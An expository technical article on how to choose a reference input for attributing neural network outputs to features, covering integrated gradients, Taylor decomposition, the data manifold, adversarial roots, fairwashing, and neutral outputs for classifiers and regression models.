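# Choosing a Reference Input for Explaining Neural Network Outputs: Close to the Data and Not Adversarial

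## What a reference input is and what is asked of it

A neural network computes an output, such as a score for the class "building", from an input, such as a photograph. Feature attribution explains one such output by dividing it among the features of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a patient's record. An attribution assigns each feature a number that measures how much it contributed to the output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. For images, researchers usually show the attribution as a heatmap, with each pixel coloured by its number.

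A pixel of medium brightness raises a score only relative to what the network would have computed if the pixel had been darker, brighter, or part of another picture. Attribution methods therefore compare the input with a second one, the reference input, and explain the difference between the two outputs by the differences between the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that when people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. Every pixel must have some value, so whoever wants the explanation has to choose an input that represents absence.

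The gradient avoids this choice because it needs only the input itself, but it can miss a feature that the output depends on. It measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though the output depends on nothing else. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish what would make an image more or less of a car, which is all the gradient shows, from what makes it a car in the first place.

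### Dividing up the difference

Taylor decomposition is one way to answer the latter. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe it for image classifiers. It starts from a root point $\tilde{x}$, a reference input at which the explained function equals zero, and approximates the function by its slope there:

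$$f(x) = \underbrace{f(\tilde{x})}_{=\,0} + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon$$

The attribution of feature $i$ is the $i$-th term of the sum, the gradient at the root point times the difference between the input and the root point. The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the second-order and higher-order terms. Most of these terms involve several features at once, and it isn't obvious how to divide them among the features, so the method neglects them. The attributions therefore add up to $f(x)$ only roughly, and the error can be large. For example, take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the root point. The gradient at the root point is zero, so both features get an attribution of 0 and $\varepsilon$ equals the entire output, 1.

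Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, leaves nothing over. Its reference input goes by the name of baseline, written $x'$. The method collects gradients all along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

IG averages the gradient along the path from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies the average for feature $i$ by the change in that feature. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. In the one-feature network above, with 0 as the baseline, IG gives $x$ the full credit of 1. For $x_1 x_2$ with the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2.

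The IG attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slopes along a path sum to the total change. This property is called completeness (or conservation), and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. For example, an attribution of −3 represents a three-unit decrease in the output.

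Both formulas contain the factor "input minus reference". Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that, under the Taylor formula, a feature gets a large attribution only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. A feature with the same value in the input and the reference gets exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. The choice of reference therefore determines which features can appear in the explanation.

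Other families of methods also depend on a reference. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), runs the network on the input and the reference, then passes the differences between neuron activations backwards through the layers until it has divided the whole output difference among the input features. Shapley-value methods such as SHAP, presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), add the features one at a time and credit each with the average change in output over all orders of adding. They commonly fill in the features still missing from a baseline or a sample of data. The popular shortcut of multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses an input of all zeros as its reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. *Local Additive Feature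 Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods whose attributions add up to a total, concludes that every such method needs a reference, whether or not its users state one.

### The same prediction with different explanations

The choice of reference can change which variable gets credit for the output, even in a simple function. Let $f = 3a + b - 2$, with input $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and output 2. The point (0, 2) has an output of 0, so it can serve as a reference. Going from there to the input, $a$ rises by 1 and contributes 3, while $b$ falls by 1 and contributes −1. The point (1, −1) also has an output of 0, so it can serve as a reference too. Going from there to the input, $a$ does not change and contributes nothing, while $b$ rises by 2 and contributes the full output of 2.

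| Reference $(a, b)$ | Output at reference | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both rows are correct. Because the function is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and $\varepsilon$ is zero, so Taylor decomposition, IG, DeepLIFT and Shapley values with a single baseline all agree on these numbers. Switching methods therefore doesn't help us choose between the rows. Completeness doesn't help either, because every point on the line $3a + b = 2$ is a root point, and moving along that line can produce any pair of contributions that adds up to 2. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with $x_1 x_2$. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the IG attributions at (1, 1) from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), and they regard both as valid answers to different comparison questions.

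The same happens in a large network. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026, preprint) adapted DeepLIFT to an image classifier called VMamba and varied only the reference over 1,000 photographs. The amount to be explained, which is the difference in the explained class's score between the photograph and the reference, averaged 8.944 with a mean-colour image as the reference and 8.928 with a black one. Both sets of attributions satisfied completeness, yet their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This is one method on one network, and the low correlation doesn't show which heatmap is better. It does show that black and mean-colour references can't be treated as interchangeable just because the network gives them nearly the same score on average.

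*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports a similar effect in the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. With a baseline in the left lobe, IG assigned the variables almost no importance when the state was near that baseline, and increasing importance as it moved towards the right lobe. A variable can look important only because its value is far from the baseline, so a heatmap is very hard to interpret unless the baseline is stated.

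### The requirements

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and to rely on knowledge of the domain, which is sensible but leaves a lot open. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate the goal more concretely with a cartoon. A hypothetical network detects buildings, and the input is a photograph of a building among trees under a sky. The root point is the same photograph with only the building blurred away. Subtracting the root point from the input leaves only the building. Multiplying that difference by the gradient at the root point gives a heatmap that highlights the parts of the building that affect the network's output. The trees and sky get zero relevance because they are identical in both pictures.

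The cartoon shows an ideal that nobody computed with a real network. Blurring the building by hand requires already knowing which pixels the object occupies, which is much of what the heatmap was supposed to show. A sharp photograph with one blurred patch is also slightly odd, which will matter below. Still, the cartoon lets us state separately each thing people want from a reference.

**A neutral output.** The output at the reference should mean "no evidence". By completeness, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they leave out any evidence already present at the reference. In the linear example, the reference (0, 3) has an output of 1. The contributions are then 3 and −2, which sum to 1 and explain only half of the output of 2. What counts as neutral depends on the task. Bach and colleagues want the state of greatest uncertainty. A positive output from their classifier means yes and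 a negative one means no, so the root points make up its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a network is tied between two classes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which for a class probability can also mean a confident no.

**Closeness to the explained input.** The blurred photograph differs from the original only where it has to. Bach and colleagues give a mathematical reason for staying close, since the neglected terms in $\varepsilon$ tend to grow with the distance from the root point. As in the cartoon, features irrelevant to the question should also have the same value in both inputs, so that they get no attribution. In the linear example, the root point nearest to (1, 1) is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.63, compared with 1.41 for (0, 2) and 2 for (1, −1). It gives positive contributions of 1.8 and 0.2. Montavon and colleagues note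 that the nearest root of a smooth function never gives a feature a negative attribution.

**Closeness to the data distribution.** A reference can be near the input and still be something that never occurs. An image with randomly set pixels is almost always noise, so real photographs must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers commonly assume that real data lie on or near a thin, curved region of that space, called the data manifold. They describe an input as off the data if it is unlike anything the data distribution produces. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, two features always have equal values in the data, so the manifold is the diagonal line and a point such as (1, 0) is off it. If the same condition holds in the linear example, all three root points considered so far are off the data, including the nearest one. The only root point with $a = b$ is (0.5,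 0.5), which is slightly farther away at 0.71 and gives yet another answer, 1.5 and 0.5.

Training gives a network no reason to compute anything sensible on a reference input far from the data, so an output of zero there may not mean "nothing here". *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) describes this problem for a classifier of tissue slides that works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which another network summarises each patch of tissue. A list of zeros may be far from the embedding of every real patch and carry an unintended meaning, even though it seems like the natural blank.

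*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) provides some experimental support from medical imaging. It reports a synthetic test with brain scans in which the true counterfactual, a realistic, minimally changed input that receives a different output, was known. The experimenters moved the baseline away from this counterfactual in steps, through approximations by generative models to an all-zero image, and the quality of the IG attributions gradually declined. The paper also proves that the attributions from any baseline differ from those of the counterfactual by at most a constant times the distance between the two, so a distant baseline may harm the attributions but need not. In the experiment, the baseline moved away from the patient's own scan and from realistic scans at the same time, so it is hard to say which of the two caused the decline.

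A baseline should not be an adversarial example, which is an input changed so slightly that its content stays the same for a person while the network's output changes greatly. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such an input can still score near zero. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce a baseline that scores zero for "elephant", and the attributions may then contain artefacts of how the baseline was constructed. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ask that a baseline also convey a complete absence of signal, so that whatever appears in the heatmap comes from the input.

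Samek and colleagues illustrate a more awkward case, in which the reference is an almost exact copy of the explained input. If such a copy replaces the blurred photograph, the building is still fully visible, but the network's building score is zero. The output is neutral and the distance to the input is minimal. Subtracting the copy from the input leaves a faint speckle with no building in it, and the heatmap divides the whole score among the specks. Samek and colleagues list finding a root point that is close to the data but not an adversarial example among the basic difficulties of explaining deep networks. Montavon and colleagues give the root nearest to the image as an example of a good root point, but that criterion doesn't exclude a near-copy. Finding the nearest root also takes a slow iterative search that may fail, which is partly why they replaced the single decomposition of the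 whole network with many simpler ones, one for each neuron.

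## Why the nearest neutral input is often adversarial

The nearest-root criterion turns the choice of a reference into an optimisation problem, which Montavon and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X}$$

Here $\xi$ stands for a candidate reference and $\mathcal{X}$ for the input domain. For photographs, the domain usually contains every array of legal pixel values, so it includes television static as well as real pictures. Nothing in the problem refers to the training data.

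For a linear score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the problem has an exact solution. Ignore the limits on pixel values for the moment. The shortest way to lower a linear function is to move straight against its weights, so the reference must have the form $x - t\,w$ for some number $t$. Its output is $f(x) - t\,\|w\|^2$, which is zero when $t = f(x)/\|w\|^2$. The nearest root is therefore

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

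and it lies at a distance of $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ from the input. For the earlier example $f = 3a + b - 2$ at (1, 1), this gives the point (0.4, 0.8). Putting the nearest root into the Taylor formula gives the attributions:

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

Each feature gets a share of the score equal to its share of the squared weights. This share doesn't depend on the feature's value $x_i$, so any two photographs with the same score get the same heatmap, even if the building is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

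Nonlinear functions behave similarly. Montavon and colleagues state that, for a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as $x - \tilde{x}$. The feature-by-feature product of these two vectors is therefore proportional to the squared gradient, so the nearest root never produces a negative attribution. This property is less reassuring than it sounds, because Taylor decomposition was supposed to go further than sensitivity analysis, which also computes the squared gradient, but at the input itself.

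### Many invisible changes

The distance $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ can be tiny for an image because so many pixels contribute to the change in the score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If a linear score gives each value a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and the photograph scores 5, then $\|w\|^2$ is 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15.05. The nearest root changes each value by 5 × 0.01 / 15.05, or about 0.0033. Digital images commonly have 256 levels of brightness, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The score therefore falls from 5 to 0 when every value changes by less than one grey level.

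This reference looks identical to the photograph. The heatmap is useless because each of the 150,528 values gets the same attribution, about 0.000033, whatever the photograph shows. Limiting pixel values barely helps. A pixel that is already black can't get darker, but changing the others slightly more compensates for this.

If each value changed by 0.0033 up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.013. The nearest root shifts it by 5, almost 400 times as much, because every change pushes the score down. In their review, Samek and colleagues give this accumulation of small effects as one reason for adversarial examples. The other is that the gradient of a deep network is noisy, which makes the network overreact to certain patterns of pixel changes.

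The formula for the nearest root can also be used to attack a classifier. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$ as the smallest change that flips the decision of a linear classifier. The two problems differ only in that an attacker has to cross the decision boundary, while someone looking for a reference stops on it. For deep networks, DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation, applies the formula, and repeats both steps from the new point until the class changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

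The measured distances were very short. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the image and the change to it as vectors, and report the average length of the change as a fraction of the length of the image. On ImageNet photographs, the fraction was 0.27% for the CaffeNet network and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. It was 2% to 3% for two networks on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, and 11% and 20% for two networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The method doesn't guarantee the shortest possible change, so the true distances may be even shorter. These networks date from 2015, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that adding adversarial examples to the training data made networks considerably more robust. The distance to the nearest tie therefore depends on the network, and anyone who wants to use the nearest root should measure it first.

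### A feature that never varies

The nearest root can also give misleading attributions with only two features. Suppose $x_2 = 0$ in all the data and the network computes $f = x_1 + 10x_2$. At the input (1, 0) the output is 1. The squared length of the weights is 1 + 100 = 101, so the nearest root is (1 − 1/101, −10/101), or about (0.990, −0.099). The attributions are 1/101 for $x_1$ and 100/101 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets about 99% of the credit even though $x_1$ accounts for every difference between outputs on the data.

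The only root on the data is (0, 0), which gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. It is ten times as far from the input as the nearest root, so a search that minimises distance will never choose it.

The weight of 10 has no effect on any prediction for real data. Replacing it with another number leaves every such prediction unchanged but moves the nearest root:

| Weight on $x_2$ | Output at (1, 0) | Nearest root | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
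|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | (0.990, −0.099) | 1% | 99% |

No test on real data could distinguish these three networks. A user who wants to know why this input scored higher than other real inputs gets the wrong answer from the nearest root. One could argue that the heatmap is still correct because the third network is more sensitive to $x_2$, but this sensitivity appears only off the data, and whether to explain behaviour there depends on the purpose of the explanation.

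A deep network has far more roots to choose from. The condition $f(\xi) = 0$ is a single equation, so in a space of 150,528 dimensions its solutions typically form a surface of 150,527 dimensions. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues observe that many roots are potentially reachable in such spaces, but only a few are meaningful, because a meaningful root must be close enough to the input and lie on the data manifold. They warn that a reference even slightly off the manifold can make the network behave in unintended ways and produce noisy, uninformative explanations.

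### Shrinking the input towards zero

One root is easy to find, but it has the opposite problem of being too far from the input. It exists for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums. If we multiply the input of such a network by a small positive number $\varepsilon$, every weighted sum shrinks by the same factor. None of the sums changes sign, so no neuron switches on or off. The input $x$ and the shrunken copy $\varepsilon x$ therefore lie in the same linear region, a part of input space where the network computes a single linear function. The output shrinks in proportion, $f(\varepsilon x) = \varepsilon f(x)$, and approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

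Taylor decomposition is exact here because the function is linear from $\varepsilon x$ to $x$, so the higher-order terms are zero. The attribution of feature $i$ is $(1 - \varepsilon)\,x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and the attributions add up to $(1 - \varepsilon) f(x)$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the attributions become the gradient times the input and add up to the full output. Montavon and colleagues present this in their tutorial as a special case in which a root is always available, so computing the attributions takes a single gradient calculation and no search.

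The review by Samek and colleagues contains two propositions about this root. The first is that, in a ReLU network without biases, IG with an all-zero baseline gives the same attributions as Taylor decomposition at $\varepsilon x$ as $\varepsilon \to 0$, because the gradient is the same at every point of the path and averaging it changes nothing. The second extends this result to LRP-0, the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Agreement among the three methods therefore does not independently confirm a heatmap. Because a single gradient of a deep network can be noisy, Samek and colleagues advise against the path from the all-zero baseline and use a smoothed version of IG in their own experiments.

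The larger problem is that $\varepsilon x$ is far from the input. For an image, it is the same picture with almost all its light removed (or almost all its contrast, if zero stands for the average colour). In their chapter, Samek and colleagues object that such a reference is usually too far away to put the prediction in context, and that this causes spurious negative attributions. For example, $f = 3a - b$ has an output of 2 at the input (1, 1). The root at the origin gives $a$ and $b$ contributions of 3 and −1, while the nearest root, (0.4, 1.2), gives them 1.8 and 0.2. The −1 correctly describes the effect of changing $b$ from 0 to 1, but it is misleading if $b = 0$ isn't a realistic alternative for this input.

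Most networks have biases, so the shortcut isn't guaranteed to work. The output at zero may not be zero, and neurons can switch on or off between zero and the input. In the earlier one-feature network, which has biases, the gradient times the input is 0 at $x = 2$, although the output is 1.

### What training leaves undetermined

Ordinary training cannot correct a weight of 10 on a feature that is always zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight of a linear model in proportion to the feature value it multiplies. If that value is zero in every training example, the weight keeps its random starting value.

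Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this has consequences for small neural networks. They assume that the data lie on a flat subspace of the input space and that training changes only the first of two layers. Every update to a neuron's weights is then a combination of training inputs, so it lies within the subspace. The part of the weights that is perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting values. If $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions are perpendicular to the data, and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at a data point, the perpendicular part of the gradient there has, with high probability, a length of at least

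$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the neurons active and half the directions off the data, the bound is about 0.35. It doesn't shrink as the images get larger, but the length of a typical image grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A change that is small compared with the image can therefore reverse the output.

Even where the gradient is steep, the output could level off before it reaches zero. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a short perpendicular change reverses the sign of the output, and that the same direction works for many inputs. This second theorem requires far more off-data directions than neurons, about 67,000 for a network with 100 neurons and 150,528 input values.

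Real images only roughly fit the assumption of a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, and 153 directions do in MNIST, whose images have 784. The proofs don't cover deep networks, although experiments in the same paper suggest that the effects might extend to them. According to the paper, starting from smaller random weights or penalizing large weights during training makes the network less sensitive to perpendicular changes. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to moving up the table towards a weight of 0, where the nearest root and the root on the data are the same.

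*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows how much this lets someone manipulate an explanation. It proves that any smooth function on a data manifold can be extended to the whole input space with freely chosen slopes perpendicular to the manifold. So for any classifier and any target heatmap, a second classifier exists that gives the same output on all the data and a heatmap close to the target. If the manifold has $d$ dimensions and the input space has $D$, the mean squared difference between the two heatmaps is at most $d/D$, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. For a 100-dimensional manifold in the 3,072-dimensional input space of CIFAR-10, this bound is about 0.03. The theorem covers the gradient, the gradient times the input and one version of LRP. It guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that someone can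 train a network to compute it.

Anders and colleagues made manipulated copies of image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained each copy to match the original's outputs and to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the similarity between the heatmaps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced the 42 whether the heatmap was computed with the gradient, the gradient times the input or IG.

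Their smallest example shows the consequences for the nearest root. A bank scores loan applicants by $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income scaled to a similar range. With the nearest root as the reference, gender accounts for 98.8% of the score. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$ to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, and gender's share at the nearest root falls below one millionth.

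A reference on the data doesn't fully solve this problem. Anders and colleagues explain the bank's classifier with the gradient times the input, whose implicit all-zero reference satisfies the tax rule. Income still gets a contribution of 400.1 times its value, and tax gets −400 times the value of income. These nearly cancel when added, but on a bar chart they are far larger than gender's contribution. The same problem arises in the earlier example where $a$ and $b$ are always equal. The functions $3a + b - 2$ and $a + 3b - 2$ agree on all such data, but with the root (0.5, 0.5) as the reference, the first gives contributions of 1.5 and 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 and 1.5. A reference on the data determines the total contribution of features that always move together, but not how that total is divided among them. Such a reference worked perfectly in the example with $x_2 = 0$ only because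 the data varied in a single feature.

Anders and colleagues propose removing the undetermined part from the explanation itself. They estimate the directions in which the data vary around the input and keep only the component of the heatmap along them. After this projection, the heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike and were less noisy, which fits the idea that much of the noise comes from directions that training did not constrain. However, estimating the directions of data variation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues describe it as a challenge for larger datasets such as ImageNet.

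### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

If adversarial examples were always off the data manifold, a strict enough restriction to realistic inputs would exclude them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether they are. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted, scaled and rotated at random, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They then attacked classifiers by changing pixels until the predicted class changed. The closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. The result was similar for handwritten characters, with a cruder estimate of the manifold.

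Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They searched for them by changing the inputs of a generative model, a network that produces images resembling the data, instead of changing pixels directly. An image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier assigns it the wrong class although the original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. One example was a handwritten 8 without its tail, and another was a pullover without its collar. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

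A reference of this kind can be realistic, close to the input and neutral in output, and still fail because it shows an 8. Such an image can occur between the original 8 and the misclassified one, where the network's output is tied between the right class and another class. The heatmap would then highlight the missing tail. This is much better than a speckle, since it shows that the network really does depend on the tail, which may be surprising. But it doesn't show what makes the picture an 8, and a user who assumed that the reference contained no 8 would misread it.

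Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes of the network. They varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and found that more data reduced both the error rate on test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly depended on the error rate. Restricting references to realistic inputs should therefore work better for a more accurate network, but higher accuracy may not improve an unrestricted nearest root.

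Whether an image is an on-manifold adversarial example depends on the true class probabilities, which nobody knows for real photographs. Stutz and colleagues instead trained a separate generative model for each class, so that an image from the model for 8s would count as an 8. With photographs of faces, most of the resulting on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A search through such a model stays near the images the model can produce, but those images may be some distance from the data.

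## Deciding what the prediction is compared with

Before searching for a reference input, we have to decide which output counts as neutral. Zero was an easy choice for the single scores in the examples so far. A network with several classes has several possible neutral outputs, and an input that is neutral by one standard may be far from neutral by another.

A classifier usually computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

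$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and cars, and its logits for a candidate reference are (8, 8, 0). Cat and dog each have a probability of almost exactly 50%, so the candidate lies on the decision boundary between them. But the cat logit is 8, far from zero, and the probability isn't spread evenly over all three classes, since car has almost none. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero if one class has a probability of 100%, and highest if all classes are equally probable. For (8, 8, 0) it is about 0.69, the same as for a fair coin toss, while the maximum for three classes is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

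### Neutral outputs for classifiers

The table shows how much the choice matters for a photograph with logits (10, 7, 1). By completeness, the attributions must add up to the number in the last column.

| Neutral output | Question | Quantity explained | Amount to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score of zero | Why is the cat score so high? | Cat logit | 10 |
| Tie with dog | Why cat rather than dog? | Cat logit minus dog logit | 3 |
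| Tie with car | Why cat rather than car? | Cat logit minus car logit | 9 |
| Uniform prediction | Why cat rather than no preference? | Cat logit minus mean logit | 4 |
| Average output (here −1) | Why more cat-like than usual? | Cat logit minus mean logit | 5 |

A class score of zero is the simplest choice, but it has no fixed meaning in a softmax network. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so (8, 8, 0) and (0, 0, −8) give the same prediction with different cat scores. A reference with a cat score of zero could also have a dog score of 9, and the network would then classify it as a dog with high confidence. Zero works better for a network with a single yes-or-no score, where it means the two answers are equally likely.

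Even then, the tie may not be where the user's decision changes. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) lets decision-makers set the neutral value at their decision threshold. If a bank rejects applicants whose probability of default is above 20%, the neutral output is 20%, and the attributions explain why an applicant is above or below that threshold.

A tie with a chosen rival class suits someone deciding between two options, such as a doctor with two diagnoses in mind. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) adds the condition that no third class may score higher than the tied pair. Without this condition, logits of (3, 3, 9) for cat, dog and car would count as a tie between cat and dog, even though the network's answer is "car". There is no default tie, because each rival has its own boundary and so its own references.

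The quantity being explained also has to match the question. The reference has logits (8, 8, 0) and the photograph has logits (10, 7, 1), with cat first and dog second. The cat score rises by 2, but its lead over the dog score rises by 3 because the dog score falls by 1. Explaining only the cat score leaves out the evidence against a dog, which is part of the answer to "why cat rather than dog?"

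### The case for maximum entropy

According to Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, people who call a baseline uninformative often don't specify for whom. A black image looks empty to a person, but a network that tells black images from white ones would treat it as decisive evidence. Tan argues that the baseline should be uninformative for the network being explained, and proposes the input with the highest entropy:

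$$x' = \arg\max_x\ H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z(x))\big)$$

Ideally, the network's prediction for the baseline gives every class the same probability. This definition doesn't depend on the input being explained, so one baseline can be used to explain all of a network's predictions. Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing an input in the direction that increases the prediction's entropy. FRInGe also uses gradients to search for a neutral input.

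Tan first tested the idea on artificial tabular data in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct attributions were known. Each baseline had the same value in every feature, and IG came closest to the correct attributions when that value was near the point of maximum entropy. MNIST digits have no correct attributions to compare with, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods instead. For two networks, the best baseline was again close to maximum entropy. For two others, whose entropy peaked far from zero, the best baseline shifted in the same direction but matched the peak less closely. The MNIST results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones because the 17 methods could share the same errors.

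Tan compared the maximum-entropy baseline with other kinds of baseline, with mixed results. The test replaced the pixels that had positive attributions and measured how far the network moved towards indecision. On a small MNIST network, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321 and no other kind scored more than 0.274. On a larger network for CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise scored 0.451, slightly higher than the maximum-entropy baseline's 0.445, and even a random heatmap scored 0.322. The test also favours Tan's proposal, because the replacement pixels come from the maximum-entropy input and the score is based on entropy.

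I think there are two larger problems with the argument itself.

Tan reasons that a trained network has learned the data distribution, so a baseline derived from the network preserves the correlations between features. But training barely constrains the output on inputs far from the data, and gradient ascent can stop at a meaningless pattern that happens to produce a uniform prediction. A uniform prediction also isn't always the right output when there is no evidence. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a network given no information about a patient should predict 1%, and a prediction of 50% would already be a serious warning. Maximum entropy is therefore most convincing when the classes are about equally common.

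### The average output and the mean input

Hentschel prefers to use the network's average output over the data as the neutral output, which reflects how common each class is. The attributions then explain why a prediction differs from that average.

If the reference is the average of all inputs, its output generally differs from the average output. Hentschel shows this with $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared term averages 2 and $x_2$ averages 0, so the average output is 2, but the output at the mean input (0, 0) is 1. Attributions computed from that reference add up to $f(x) - 1$ instead of $f(x) - 2$, and collecting more data doesn't remove the discrepancy.

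Hentschel found the same problem in a network that classified small images of digits with 98% accuracy. Hentschel measured each reference's distance from the average logits, scaled by how much the logits vary. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, and 0.27 for the averaged outputs of 100 randomly chosen real images. Hentschel's own solution weights real examples by how close their outputs are to the neutral output.

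Using an average still requires choosing which scale to average on and whose outputs to include. For example, two inputs with log-odds of 0 and 4 have probabilities of 50% and 98%. The average probability is 74%, but the average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. As for whose outputs to include, a rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with all applicants or only with those who got a loan, and these groups have different averages.

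### Reference values for regression

A regression network predicts a quantity, such as a price or an energy, and has no decision boundary to supply a neutral output. Explaining a house price relative to zero would mostly explain why the house is worth anything at all. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, therefore ask the user to set a reference value $\tilde{y}$ and explain

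$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

The question becomes, for example, why an item is worth 1,200 dollars today instead of its usual 1,000. The attributions are in dollars and add up to the 200-dollar difference.

Their main example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. One bidder offers 1,100 and the other 900. With a reference value of 0, each bidder gets roughly half the credit. Shapley values with two zero bids as the baseline, for instance, give them 650 and 450, because either bidder alone would have raised the price well above zero. But if the seller values the item at 1,000 and would not sell for less, only the first bidder contributes to the seller's gain. With a reference value of 1,000, the first bidder gets 100 and the second gets nothing.

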